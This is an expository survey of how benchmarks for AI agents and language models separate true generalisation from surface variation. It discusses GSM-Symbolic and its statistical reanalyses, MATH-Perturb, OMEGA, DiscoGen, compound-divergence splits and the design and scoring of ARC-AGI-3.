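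A new level can also be hard to distinguish from a change of rules. In Kinetix, the whole machine is part of the starting position, so a new machine is only a new task under Zhang and colleagues' definition. But the same motor command may drive a car forwards in one level and topple a tower in another, which for the agent is much like a change of rules.

Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical test of whether two environments $E$ and $E'$ differ from the agent's point of view. Let $z_{1:H}$ be the record of everything the agent observes, does and receives as feedback over $H$ steps. Their distance is

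$$d(E,E')=\sup_{\pi}\,D\bigl(P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E),\;P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E')\bigr)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the supremum picks the policy $\pi$ that exposes the largest difference. A distance of zero means that no policy under consideration can tell the environments apart. This usefully excludes programs that differ only in their hidden code. But merely repainting the walls of a maze also gives a distance greater than zero. Zhang and colleagues ask for "meaningfully different" rules, and the formula cannot identify those without a decision about which ability the test should measure.

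The paper by Zhang and colleagues contains no experiments. They argue formally that training in one environment maximises performance there, but not necessarily average performance across many. This is correct and explains why success under one set of rules may not carry over to another, but it does not show that practice with many sets of rules will produce an agent that can learn a new one. They also assume that the agent can keep learning after it meets the new rules, whereas most tests in this field are zero-shot.

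*PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025) could be used to run the missing experiment. It is built around PuzzleScript, a simple language in which hobbyists write puzzle games. Earle and colleagues collected more than 26,000 game files, then kept only the latest version of each game, which reduced the set to just over 8,000. The rules are short instructions for changing patterns on a grid, so a person or a program can also write new ones. In the games they selected for testing, the number of rules ranges from none, where the player only steers several figures at once, to 44.

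So far, Earle and colleagues have used the collection to compare methods within each game. A plain search over sequences of moves completely solved half of the selected games. Reinforcement learning did less well, partly because the agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal. In *Atlas Shrank*, where the player builds stairs from boulders, the agent tended to stand directly below an exit several floors up. Language models did poorly, although the researchers say they still need to test newer ones.

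These results don't directly measure transfer between rule sets, because each reinforcement-learning agent played the same game it had trained on. Earle and colleagues say that the range of games avoids overfitting, but it can do so only if researchers train an agent on some of the games and test it on others. Researchers would also have to check that the games differ in substance, since someone could present a game as new after only replacing its crates with boulders.

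Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several objections to their programme. Carefully made environments with reliable scoring may be worth more than many generated ones. An agent for a single stable piece of software may need only a wide range of tasks under its existing rules. Critics also warn that agents trained on synthetic worlds may learn the quirks of the collection and then fail on real systems. Zhang and colleagues reply that generators allow controlled changes of rules, which real systems rarely provide. Such changes would help show whether an agent has learned these quirks, but only tests on real systems can show how much the quirks matter there.

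## Do the same doubts apply to language models?

Researchers who train a game-playing agent know which levels it has practised on, because they chose the seeds. They rarely know which test questions a language model has already seen. The model has learned from much of the public internet, which may include the questions, their solutions or close copies of both, and many developers don't disclose how much their training data overlaps with a given test. Outsiders can't compute a generalisation gap without knowing what was in the training set.

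To test whether a language model generalises, researchers usually start with questions that have been public for years and write a program that produces new versions of them. They then compare the model's scores on the originals and the new versions. A lower score on the new versions suggests that the model remembered something about the originals, but the model may never have seen them, and the new versions may be harder. Procgen largely avoids both problems, because the experimenter picks the training levels and a single generator makes both the training and test levels.

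### One word problem and its template

Karl Cobbe and Christopher Hesse, who helped create Procgen, published GSM8K with others in 2021. It is a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The solver must find how many balls were in the tube, which is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

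In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned this problem and 99 others into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. The last column of the table shows one way to fill in the toy template.

| Quantity | Original | Range in the template | A possible new version |
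|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 40 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 25 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 |
| All toys | 62 | 100 to 500 | 215 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 120 |

The template is a small generator. It can produce about 100 million sets of numbers without changing any names, because any three counts and any answer within these ranges add up to a permitted total. The same three subtractions solve every version. The numbers are therefore surface variation if the claim is that a model can turn a story into the right calculation, but they are structural if the claim is that it calculates reliably, because models make more mistakes with longer numbers.

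### What happened when the numbers changed

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models, giving each model eight worked examples before every question. Twenty-two of the models averaged lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names made little difference to the average, while changing the numbers lowered it more. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that should not affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

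| Model | Originals | New versions | Two extra clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The models they tested are now at least two years old, and GPT-4o already scored close to the maximum on the ordinary new versions of the questions. The scores are therefore mainly of historical interest, but the argument over how to interpret them applies to any test made from templates.

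Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that 100 original questions are too few to establish most of these drops. They tested each model separately and found a statistically significant difference for only four of the 25. Three did worse on the new versions, and one, Llama 3 8B without instruction tuning, did better. Two of these four differences are doubtful. The published average and standard deviation on the new versions are identical for Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned counterpart, and the same is true of Gemma 7B, one of the three that did worse, which looks like a copying mistake.

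The critics also disputed the meaning of the variation between sets. Each of the 50 sets contains one version of every problem, and Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues found this striking, since the steps needed to solve a problem never change. To see how much variation to expect, let $p_t$ be the chance that a model solves a random version of problem $t$, and $\bar p$ the average of these chances. If the versions are independent draws, the number of correct answers in a set of 100 has variance

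$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}p_t(1-p_t)=100\,\bar p(1-\bar p)-\sum_{t=1}^{100}(p_t-\bar p)^2$$

If every problem were equally hard for Gemma 2 9B, its score would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0 points so, as Ivanova and colleagues argue, the variation is no larger than chance would produce.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a true reasoner would solve either all the versions of a problem or none, which would make the variance zero. But by the formula, Gemma 2 9B would get one right and one wrong on two random versions of the same problem about 18% of the time, and GPT-4o about 7% of the time. The details of a version therefore affected the answers, but we can't tell from the variance whether the model misread the story or made an arithmetic mistake.

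### Were the new versions harder?

The toy template can't reproduce the problem it came from, because its ranges exclude the original total and answer. Ivanova and colleagues measured how accurately two small models add numbers of different lengths, then estimated the effect of the template's larger numbers. Phi-3.5-mini's estimated chance of getting all three sums right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark. However, the estimated effect for Llama 3 8B was only 0.8 points. A single template also may not be typical.

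Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's answers, and 98.9% were correct on GSM8K compared with 98.3% on the new versions. Over a four-step solution, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 7.9. Arithmetic mistakes therefore seem too rare to explain the whole drop, at least for this model. However, the researchers concede in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

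Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights. Their analysis allows some problems to be harder than others. If $P$ is the chance of a correct answer, it assumes that

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1 v+u_t$$

where $v$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ is an adjustment for problem $t$. A model's performance changes between originals and new versions if $\beta_1$ differs from zero. They found a significant change for 8 of the 20 models.

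They then added a measure of how large the numbers in a question are, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The original toy problem scores 5.1 and the new version in the table above scores 6.8. Across the benchmark, the new versions tended to have larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. After allowing for this, half of the eight cases were no longer significant.

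The prompt format mattered too. Długosz and colleagues tried four other formats, two in ordinary language and two that asked for a short Python program. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant in any of them. If the change came from a fixed inability to reason, it should not depend on how the worked examples are laid out.

These reanalyses don't prove the drop is zero, since a test with 100 problems can miss small effects. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline when they compared seven models from different families together. A small drop is plausible for many models of that generation, but larger numbers in the problems, memorised questions and poor reasoning could each have contributed.

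Results in English may not hold in other languages. MGSM-Pro applies the same technique to questions in nine languages, making five versions of each by changing names, digits and irrelevant context. When the digits change, performance drops sharply in many languages with little training text, according to a summary published by Mila, a Quebec research institute.

### Clauses that should not matter

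The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse on such problems, and called these results the most interesting in the study.

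*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy on these fell about as much as in 2024. However, GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

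One clause that failed the check gives an item's sale price last month as €12, which leaves some doubt about which price to use. One that passed describes a bulk discount for a quantity the customer isn't buying. The study concludes that the models were reasonably guessing that the extra information mattered. Progress since 2024 can't explain GPT-4o's results, because the study used the version that was current when the original paper appeared.

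The filtering may also have made the test too easy. A language model that tends to use an irrelevant number may also tend to call it ambiguous, so the check could have removed the clauses that mislead such models. Claude Opus 4.6 would have kept 36% of the clauses and GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so the judgement is uncertain. Under Claude's judgement, the accuracy loss was still indistinguishable from zero. Ambiguity does not excuse all the errors from 2024. Small kiwis still count towards a total, and o1-preview adjusted a shopping bill for last year's prices when the question asked what the customer should pay now.

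### Changing the method instead of the numbers

A model that has learned a fixed procedure for each familiar type of problem can handle any change of names and numbers, as long as its arithmetic is good. To detect this, a tester has to change the problem so that the procedure no longer works.

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions. They wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, with as few edits as possible. The original method still solves the simple version but fails on the hard one. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so a model can't succeed by repeating the old answer.

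In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give presentations, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. Only 20 of the 720 ordered choices of three speakers meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of 20 attempts. In about a third of its mistakes, it treated the new condition as if it were the old one and answered 1/12.

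| Model | Originals | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models in the study scored much lower on the hard versions than on the originals. o1-mini's score did not fall when only the details changed, but it fell 16 points when the method had to change. Varying only the numbers would not have revealed this weakness.

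But the hard versions are also harder in other ways. For example, the editors raised the degree of polynomials or removed a symmetry that had simplified the problem, so a model could fail because it lacks the necessary mathematics. To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers to hard versions of problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They estimate that misapplied memories caused 40% of such errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though these figures are rough because the sample is so small. Equally difficult edits after which the old method still worked would have been a useful control.

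The same data contain an unusually clear case of memorisation. The 279 problems come from both the published training set and the published test set of MATH. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the originals from the training set but 5% of those from the test set. It solved between 7% and 8% of the simple versions in both groups. Its advantage on the training problems almost disappeared once their details changed, much as happens with an agent that has memorised its mazes. For most of the other models, the smaller drops on simple versions also came mainly from problems in the training set.

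Huang and colleagues did not let the models run code, because a short program that tries every possibility can solve many of the hard versions. For a model that can run code, a change that makes the textbook method fail may be only surface variation, just as a new layout is for a mouse that follows the wall. Whether a problem needs a new idea therefore depends partly on the tools the model may use.

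### Harder problems, new combinations and new strategies

Editing problems by hand is slow, and the researchers still don't know what the model was trained on. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) addressed both difficulties by building 40 problem generators, for topics including algebra, geometry and logic puzzles, and training a model further on the generated problems. They couldn't know everything in the model's earlier training data, but they controlled what it was trained on last. They used the generators for three kinds of test.

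| What changes | Problems in training | Problems in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Count the rectangles in an octagon with its diagonals | Count them in a twelve-sided polygon |
| Combination of skills | Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Strategy | Count words of five letters by listing cases | Count words of *n* letters, where listing cases becomes unmanageable |

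The complexity test is a form of extrapolation, and the test of combined skills is a combination holdout. The last row involves a change that most game tests do not isolate. For example, suppose the task is to count the different *n*-letter words that can be made from *n* − 1 copies each of the letters a, b and c. Listing cases by the number of c's takes longer as *n* grows. It is much quicker to count all 3<sup>*n*</sup> strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter *n* times.

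Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 1,000 problems per experiment. Training on the two lowest levels of complexity often improved accuracy on the third. In logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points on the two trained levels and by 53 on the third. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. But when the model trained on finding common divisors at levels 1 to 4, its accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3%.

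Combinations improved much less. The model often reached about 70% or more on each skill separately, but its accuracy on problems that needed both usually rose by only a few points or not at all. Some shortfall is expected, because a model that applies each of two skills correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only 49% of problems that need both. Even so, a large improvement in both skills should have produced some improvement in the combination. Two pairs of related skills did produce gains, of 7.5 and 15 points, but these shrank when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a similar one.

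The models developed almost no new strategies. Accuracy on problems that required them usually stayed close to zero. In one case, training on ordinary problems about finding a matrix's rank raised accuracy on other problems of the same kind by 56 points, but lowered it from 70% to 40% on problems that called for a different approach.

These results show that a model can improve on unseen problems from a generator without improving on either combinations or new strategies. They come from a small model trained briefly, so they don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning.

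Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025 without training them: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All did well on the simplest problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero as complexity rose. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers about matrix rank, calculation fell from about 65% of the text at the lowest complexity level to below 40% at the highest, and guesses took its place. Its calculations were more accurate at higher levels, so arithmetic mistakes were probably not the main cause of failure, at least in this family of problems. Later models may calculate for longer before they guess, so we can't infer their performance from these scores.

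### Billions of tasks from 171 parts

Generators now also produce long assignments for AI agents that write and run code. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, which generates tasks in which an agent must invent part of a machine-learning program, such as the loss function, which measures how wrong a network's answers are. The agent can run experiments on some datasets, and DiscoGen then scores the agent's program on datasets the agent has not seen.

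DiscoGen supports about 99.3 billion tasks. They come from 14 areas of machine learning, such as image classification, with 60 replaceable program parts and 97 datasets between them. For an area with *m* program parts, *d* datasets and *b* versions of the underlying code, the number of tasks is usually

$$N=2\cdot 3\cdot b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1)$$

The 2 is for starting from empty files or working code, and the 3 is for scoring by performance, speed or energy use. The agent must write at least one of the *m* parts, which leaves $2^m-1$ choices. Each dataset can be used for experiments, the final test or neither, which gives $3^d$ arrangements. The remaining terms exclude the arrangements with no dataset for experiments or none for the test.

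Each extra dataset nearly triples an area's task count, so multi-agent reinforcement learning, which has the most datasets (17), accounts for 97.4 billion tasks, or 98% of the total. The median area has about 60,000. An eighteenth dataset would add 195 billion tasks to the largest area. Goldie and colleagues recommend picking the area first and then a task within it, since a random draw from all tasks would almost always come from that same area.

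A better sign of variety is whether different tasks favour different agents. Goldie and colleagues tested three language models on a fixed selection of tasks and compared the models' rankings across tasks. The average correlation between rankings was about 0.4, so the tasks overlap in what they measure but are far from interchangeable. Tasks were also harder when models had to write more parts of the program at once. On the same selection, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a working program 71% of the time when it had to write one part and 41% of the time when it had to write them all.

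A working program may still be a poor one, so Goldie and colleagues included the standard human-written code in the comparison, and it earned a higher overall rating than any of the three agents. A baseline matters even more when an agent starts from working code. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 delivered a valid program in 92% of such tasks, compared with 75% when it started from empty files. An agent that returned the working code unchanged would presumably also pass. Reports of such success rates should therefore include the score of an agent that does nothing, just as reports of Procgen returns should include the score of a random agent.

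### New problems and new kinds of problem

A model can be tested on a new problem from a familiar template, a new template of a familiar type, or a type of task it was not trained on. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the last two on a small scale. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems from 50 templates with one extra clause each. Its accuracy rose slightly on new templates with one extra clause and fell on those with two. They take this as a sign that more training data will not improve reasoning, but results from a single small model are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

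Goldie and colleagues ran a more direct comparison. They kept the agent's language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrite the agent's instructions 30 times based on its results. They varied the number of different tasks used for this from one to 30. They then tested the agent on new tasks, both in areas used for the rewriting and in areas they had held out. The table shows the agent's ratings on the unseen datasets, with 95% confidence intervals. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

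| Different tasks used to improve the instructions | Familiar areas | Held-out areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 (940–990) | 983 (954–1011) |
| 5 | 978 (955–1002) | 994 (966–1022) |
| 10 | 991 (967–1014) | 1000 (973–1028) |
| 30 | 1067 (1042–1093) | 1024 (995–1052) |

In familiar areas, instructions based on 30 tasks were rated 102 points higher than those based on one task. In held-out areas, they were rated 41 points higher. The 102-point gain is well outside the margin of error. The 41-point gain is less certain because the intervals overlap, although the rating rose with each increase in the number of tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the instructions also shifted from the details of particular tasks to more general advice about machine learning, which fits these results.

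The held-out areas are still part of DiscoGen, so their tasks have the same file layout, split between visible and hidden datasets, and way of submitting a program. Some of the gain could therefore come from better handling of the format. To rule that out, researchers would have to test the improved agent on research tasks that another team designed independently.

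## How can a test be built that tells the two apart?

Researchers have tried two ways to distinguish an agent that has learned the intended task from one that only copes with surface variation. Some build generators with settings that control exactly how the test levels differ from the training levels. Others use hand-designed tasks and keep them secret, so that neither the agent nor its developers can practise on them.

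### Generators with settings

Kirk and colleagues prefer a hybrid design to purely seed-based tests. The researcher sets the factors that matter for the experiment, and the program generates the rest at random. They still want some random generation because it is often the only practical way to produce enough different layouts.

They give two examples. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game, a program builds the layouts, but the researcher can control how the game looks and, to some extent, how complicated the layouts are. MiniHack, a set of grid worlds based on the dungeon game NetHack, gives the researcher more control. A researcher can write out an entire level in a description language, or specify only some parts and leave the others to chance. For instance, they could put a locked door and its key in every level and let the program arrange the walls.

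Settings help only if researchers use them. Kirk and colleagues note that experiments with MiniHack commonly train agents on nearly the full range of seeds and hold out a few, which tests for little more than memorisation. Adding settings to an existing generator also takes work. It is usually easier to make the generator record the properties of each finished level, which would still let a tester sort the failures by maze size or artwork.

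If the environment has adjustable settings, a tester can also keep the seed and change one factor. If an agent solves a level and then fails on a copy that differs only in the colour of the walls, the layout can't be the reason. An agent that samples its actions at random from its policy needs several attempts at each copy, because a single failure could be due to chance.

### An invented example with 100 combinations

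Suppose an agent enters a room with four objects and is told, for example, to "go to the red star". One object is the target, one matches only its colour, one matches only its shape, and one matches neither. With 5 colours, 5 shapes and 4 room layouts, there are 100 combinations of target and layout. The seed determines everything else, such as where the objects stand. The claim is that the agent has learned colour and shape as separate properties and can combine them.

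An agent that picks an object at random and always reaches it succeeds 25% of the time. One that picks by colour alone or shape alone succeeds 50%. Every level therefore separates the intended goal from these two proxies.

The tester withholds 10 of the 25 pairs of colour and shape, chosen so that each colour and each shape loses two pairs. The remaining 15 pairs, in all four layouts, make 60 training combinations. Each colour and each shape occurs in 12 of them and each layout in 15. The withheld pairs must not appear in training even as wrong objects. In the test, they should appear both as targets and as wrong objects, since otherwise the agent could succeed by walking to the only unfamiliar object.

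| Test levels | Success (%) | A high score would support the claim that the agent can |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds of the 60 training combinations | 90 | Follow familiar instructions when the objects have moved |
| The other 40 combinations | 55 | Combine a known colour with a known shape |
| A sixth colour | 20 | Cope with a colour it has never met |
| Larger rooms, familiar combinations | 20 | Follow familiar instructions over longer distances |

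The 90% is good evidence for the claim in its row. It also shows that the agent uses both properties on familiar pairs, because using only one would give 50%. But the agent may have learned "red star" as a single thing, without learning that red and star are separable.

If the agent had learned the two properties separately, it should do about as well on new pairs. Instead it scores 55%, barely more than an agent that uses only one property. The 40 withheld combinations may simply be harder, perhaps because some of the shapes are difficult to make out in dark colours. The tester should check this by training a second agent on all 100 combinations. If it scores about 90% on the same 40, the first agent lost its 35 points because the pairings were new to it.

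The 20% score with a sixth colour is weaker evidence about combining, because the agent had no chance to learn the new colour's name, although it might have worked out the answer by elimination. But an agent that ignored the unknown word and went by shape would have scored 50%, so the new colour seems to have disrupted its use of shape too.

In the larger rooms, the colours and shapes are familiar, so an agent that fails may just have run out of time. The tester can find out by recording whether it reached a wrong object or none at all. Averaging these two tests into one "extrapolation" score would hide the difference.

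With 1,000 levels in each row, the margin of error is 4.3 points, so the drop from 90% to 55% is far too large to be luck. But the second row contains only ten new pairs of colour and shape, no matter how many seeds the tester uses. The tester could train five agents and withhold a different set of ten pairs from each, so that every pair is new to two of them. Measuring the random floor separately for each row would also help, since a random agent is less likely to reach the target in a larger room.

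Which features the tester should withhold depends on the claim being tested. If the claim were about planning routes, colour and shape would be surface variation, and the tester should withhold layouts instead. Four layouts would be too few for that test.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

The tester could instead have chosen 60 training combinations that include every pair of colour and shape, each in only two or three of the four layouts. There would still be 40 combinations withheld, and every colour, shape and layout would still be equally common. But the agent would have seen every kind of object in training, and would only have to recognise it in another layout. A high score on these 40 combinations would be much weaker evidence that the agent can combine colour and shape.

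Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) provide a way to measure this difference in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They call the parts of an example atoms and the combinations of those parts compounds. A good split keeps the frequencies of atoms similar in training and test, but makes the frequencies of compounds as different as possible. If the atom frequencies also differed, an agent might fail because it had rarely seen a part in training, rather than because it couldn't combine familiar parts.

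In one of their examples, an agent trains on the questions "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test then asks "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The agent has seen all the parts in training, but not in these combinations.

To compare two frequency distributions $P$ and $Q$, Keysers and colleagues measure how much they overlap. Let $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ be the shares of item $i$ in each. The measure, known as the Chernoff coefficient, is

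$$C_\alpha(P,Q)=\sum_i P(i)^{\alpha}\,Q(i)^{1-\alpha}$$

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Let $V$ be the training set and $W$ the test set, and write $F_A$ and $F_C$ for the frequencies of atoms and compounds in a set. The atom divergence and compound divergence are

$$D_A=1-C_{0.5}\bigl(F_A(V),F_A(W)\bigr),\qquad D_C=1-C_{0.1}\bigl(F_C(V),F_C(W)\bigr)$$

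The calculation is short when every object has two parts. The next table shows invented frequencies, in per cent, for a strict split and a leaky one.

| Object | Strict split, training | Strict split, test | Leaky split, training | Leaky split, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Blue circle | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Red circle | 0 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Blue square | 0 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

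Half of the objects are red and half are square in every column, so the atom divergence is 0 for both splits. In the strict split, no object occurs in both training and test, so every term of the sum is 0 and the compound divergence is 1. For the leaky split,

$$D_C=1-2\left(0.45^{0.1}\times0.05^{0.9}+0.05^{0.1}\times0.45^{0.9}\right)\approx0.15$$

Including a few red circles and blue squares therefore removes most of the divergence. Keysers and colleagues chose the exponent 0.1 because they consider whether a compound occurs in training more important than how often it does. With an exponent of 0.5, the leaky split would have a divergence of 0.40 and look more demanding than it is.

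The measure also distinguishes the two ways of choosing 60 combinations when compounds are pairs of colour and shape. The divergence is then 1 if the tester withholds ten pairs and about 0.01 if every pair occurs in training. When compounds are whole combinations of colour, shape and layout, the divergence is 1 in both cases. The tester therefore has to decide which combinations matter before interpreting the divergence.

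Keysers and colleagues applied their method to 239,357 generated questions, mostly about films, that a model has to translate into database queries. Their generator records every rule it uses for a question. The rules are the atoms, and groups of rules that work together are the compounds. They used each question pattern with only one set of names, so the total isn't inflated by questions that differ only in their names. The table compares several ways of dividing the questions into training and test sets.

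| How the test questions differ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Length of the query | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| Query patterns that never occur in training | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Chosen for high compound divergence (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694 to 0.713 |

A test made entirely of new query patterns is less strict than it sounds. Its compound divergence is almost zero, because the new patterns consist of smaller groups of rules that are common in training. The three kinds of neural network that the researchers tried, all now long out of date, did worse as compound divergence rose, and the relationship was surprisingly strong. In the three high-divergence splits, average query length also differed between the training and test sets, with a ratio of 0.73 to 0.84, so new combinations were not the only difficulty.

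Other researchers have adapted the measure to material that no generator produced. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies it to annotated videos with 97 kinds of verb and 300 kinds of noun. The researchers assigned videos to training or test until the atom divergence was below 0.02 and the compound divergence above 0.6. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) applies it to questions that people wrote, defining compounds from the formal translation of each question and then swapping examples between the sets as long as the divergence increases. A tester can therefore measure new combinations in hand-made tests too, if someone labels the parts.

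High compound divergence does not guarantee that a test is relevant. A tester could get a compound divergence of 1 by withholding certain pairings of wall colour and floor colour, but an agent that plans routes has no reason to attend to either colour.

### Tasks that are new to the developers

A combination is new to an agent only if whoever trained the agent left that combination out of training. An experimenter who trains a game-playing agent can guarantee this, but someone testing a commercial language model can't. If the generator is public, a developer can train on all 100 combinations without the tester knowing.

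The AI researcher François Chollet raised a broader version of this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how well it performs a particular task. Good performance on a known task may come from extensive practice or from strategies that its developers built in. A test of broad generalisation therefore needs tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

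Chollet's first set of such tasks, ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each gives a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), from the foundation Chollet co-founded, explains how generated tasks can undermine even a secret test of this kind. A developer can have a model invent and solve more puzzles in the same format, then train on the reasoning behind the solutions that a checking program confirms. After millions of puzzles, the training covers the format so densely that the secret puzzles contain little that is new.

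The foundation believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, whether or not anyone intended it. It reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the mapping. This is good evidence that the model had seen such puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much of its score depended on that.

This argument applies to any test that resembles the practice material, whether or not a generator produced it. Hand-made puzzles are just as vulnerable once someone can imitate them in bulk. But with a public generator, the developer doesn't have to write an imitation.

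### How people made the ARC-AGI-3 games

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a small game studio, where developers designed 135 puzzle games by hand. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so they require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics the player has already met. A later level therefore resembles a combination holdout, except that the player learns the parts during the same game.

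The developers had a practical check for whether two games were different enough. They asked whether a single program could solve both games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end. If $|p_A|$ and $|p_B|$ are the lengths of the separate solutions and $|p_{AB}|$ is the length of the joint one, the games are probably too similar when

$$|p_{AB}|\le\tfrac12\bigl(|p_A|+|p_B|\bigr)$$

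If the same wall-following program solves two mazes, the pair would fail this check, because one copy of the program is half as long as two. All 100,352 layouts in the earlier maze example would count as one game. The check compares what a player has to do, unlike a count of levels or a histogram. Its weakness is that a shorter joint program may exist that nobody has thought of.

The studio also ran programs that played the games with random moves. Beyond the tutorial levels, random moves should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, so the baseline score from random play is negligible. Then ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish.

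The foundation published 25 of the games, uses another 55 to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The secret games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles. Scores on the public games don't count towards the official ranking. To show why, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

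### What the scores mean

An ARC-AGI-3 score is not a percentage of games solved. If a level takes the agent $a$ actions and the human reference is $h$ actions, the level's score is

$$\min\left(1.15,\;(h/a)^2\right)$$

as *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the public games, writes it. The human reference is a slightly better than typical result among the people who completed the level. An agent that needs ten times as many actions earns 1% for the level. Later levels count for more, and an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by being very quick on others.

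The squared ratio penalises patient search, which a simple success rate rewards. A mouse that explores every corridor would lose most of its points even if it always found the cheese. But different kinds of play can produce the same score. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human reference would score about 63%, and so could one that matched the reference in most games and failed in the others.

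| Date in 2026 | Model | Software around the model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official set-up | 0.50 |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official set-up | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official set-up | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 |

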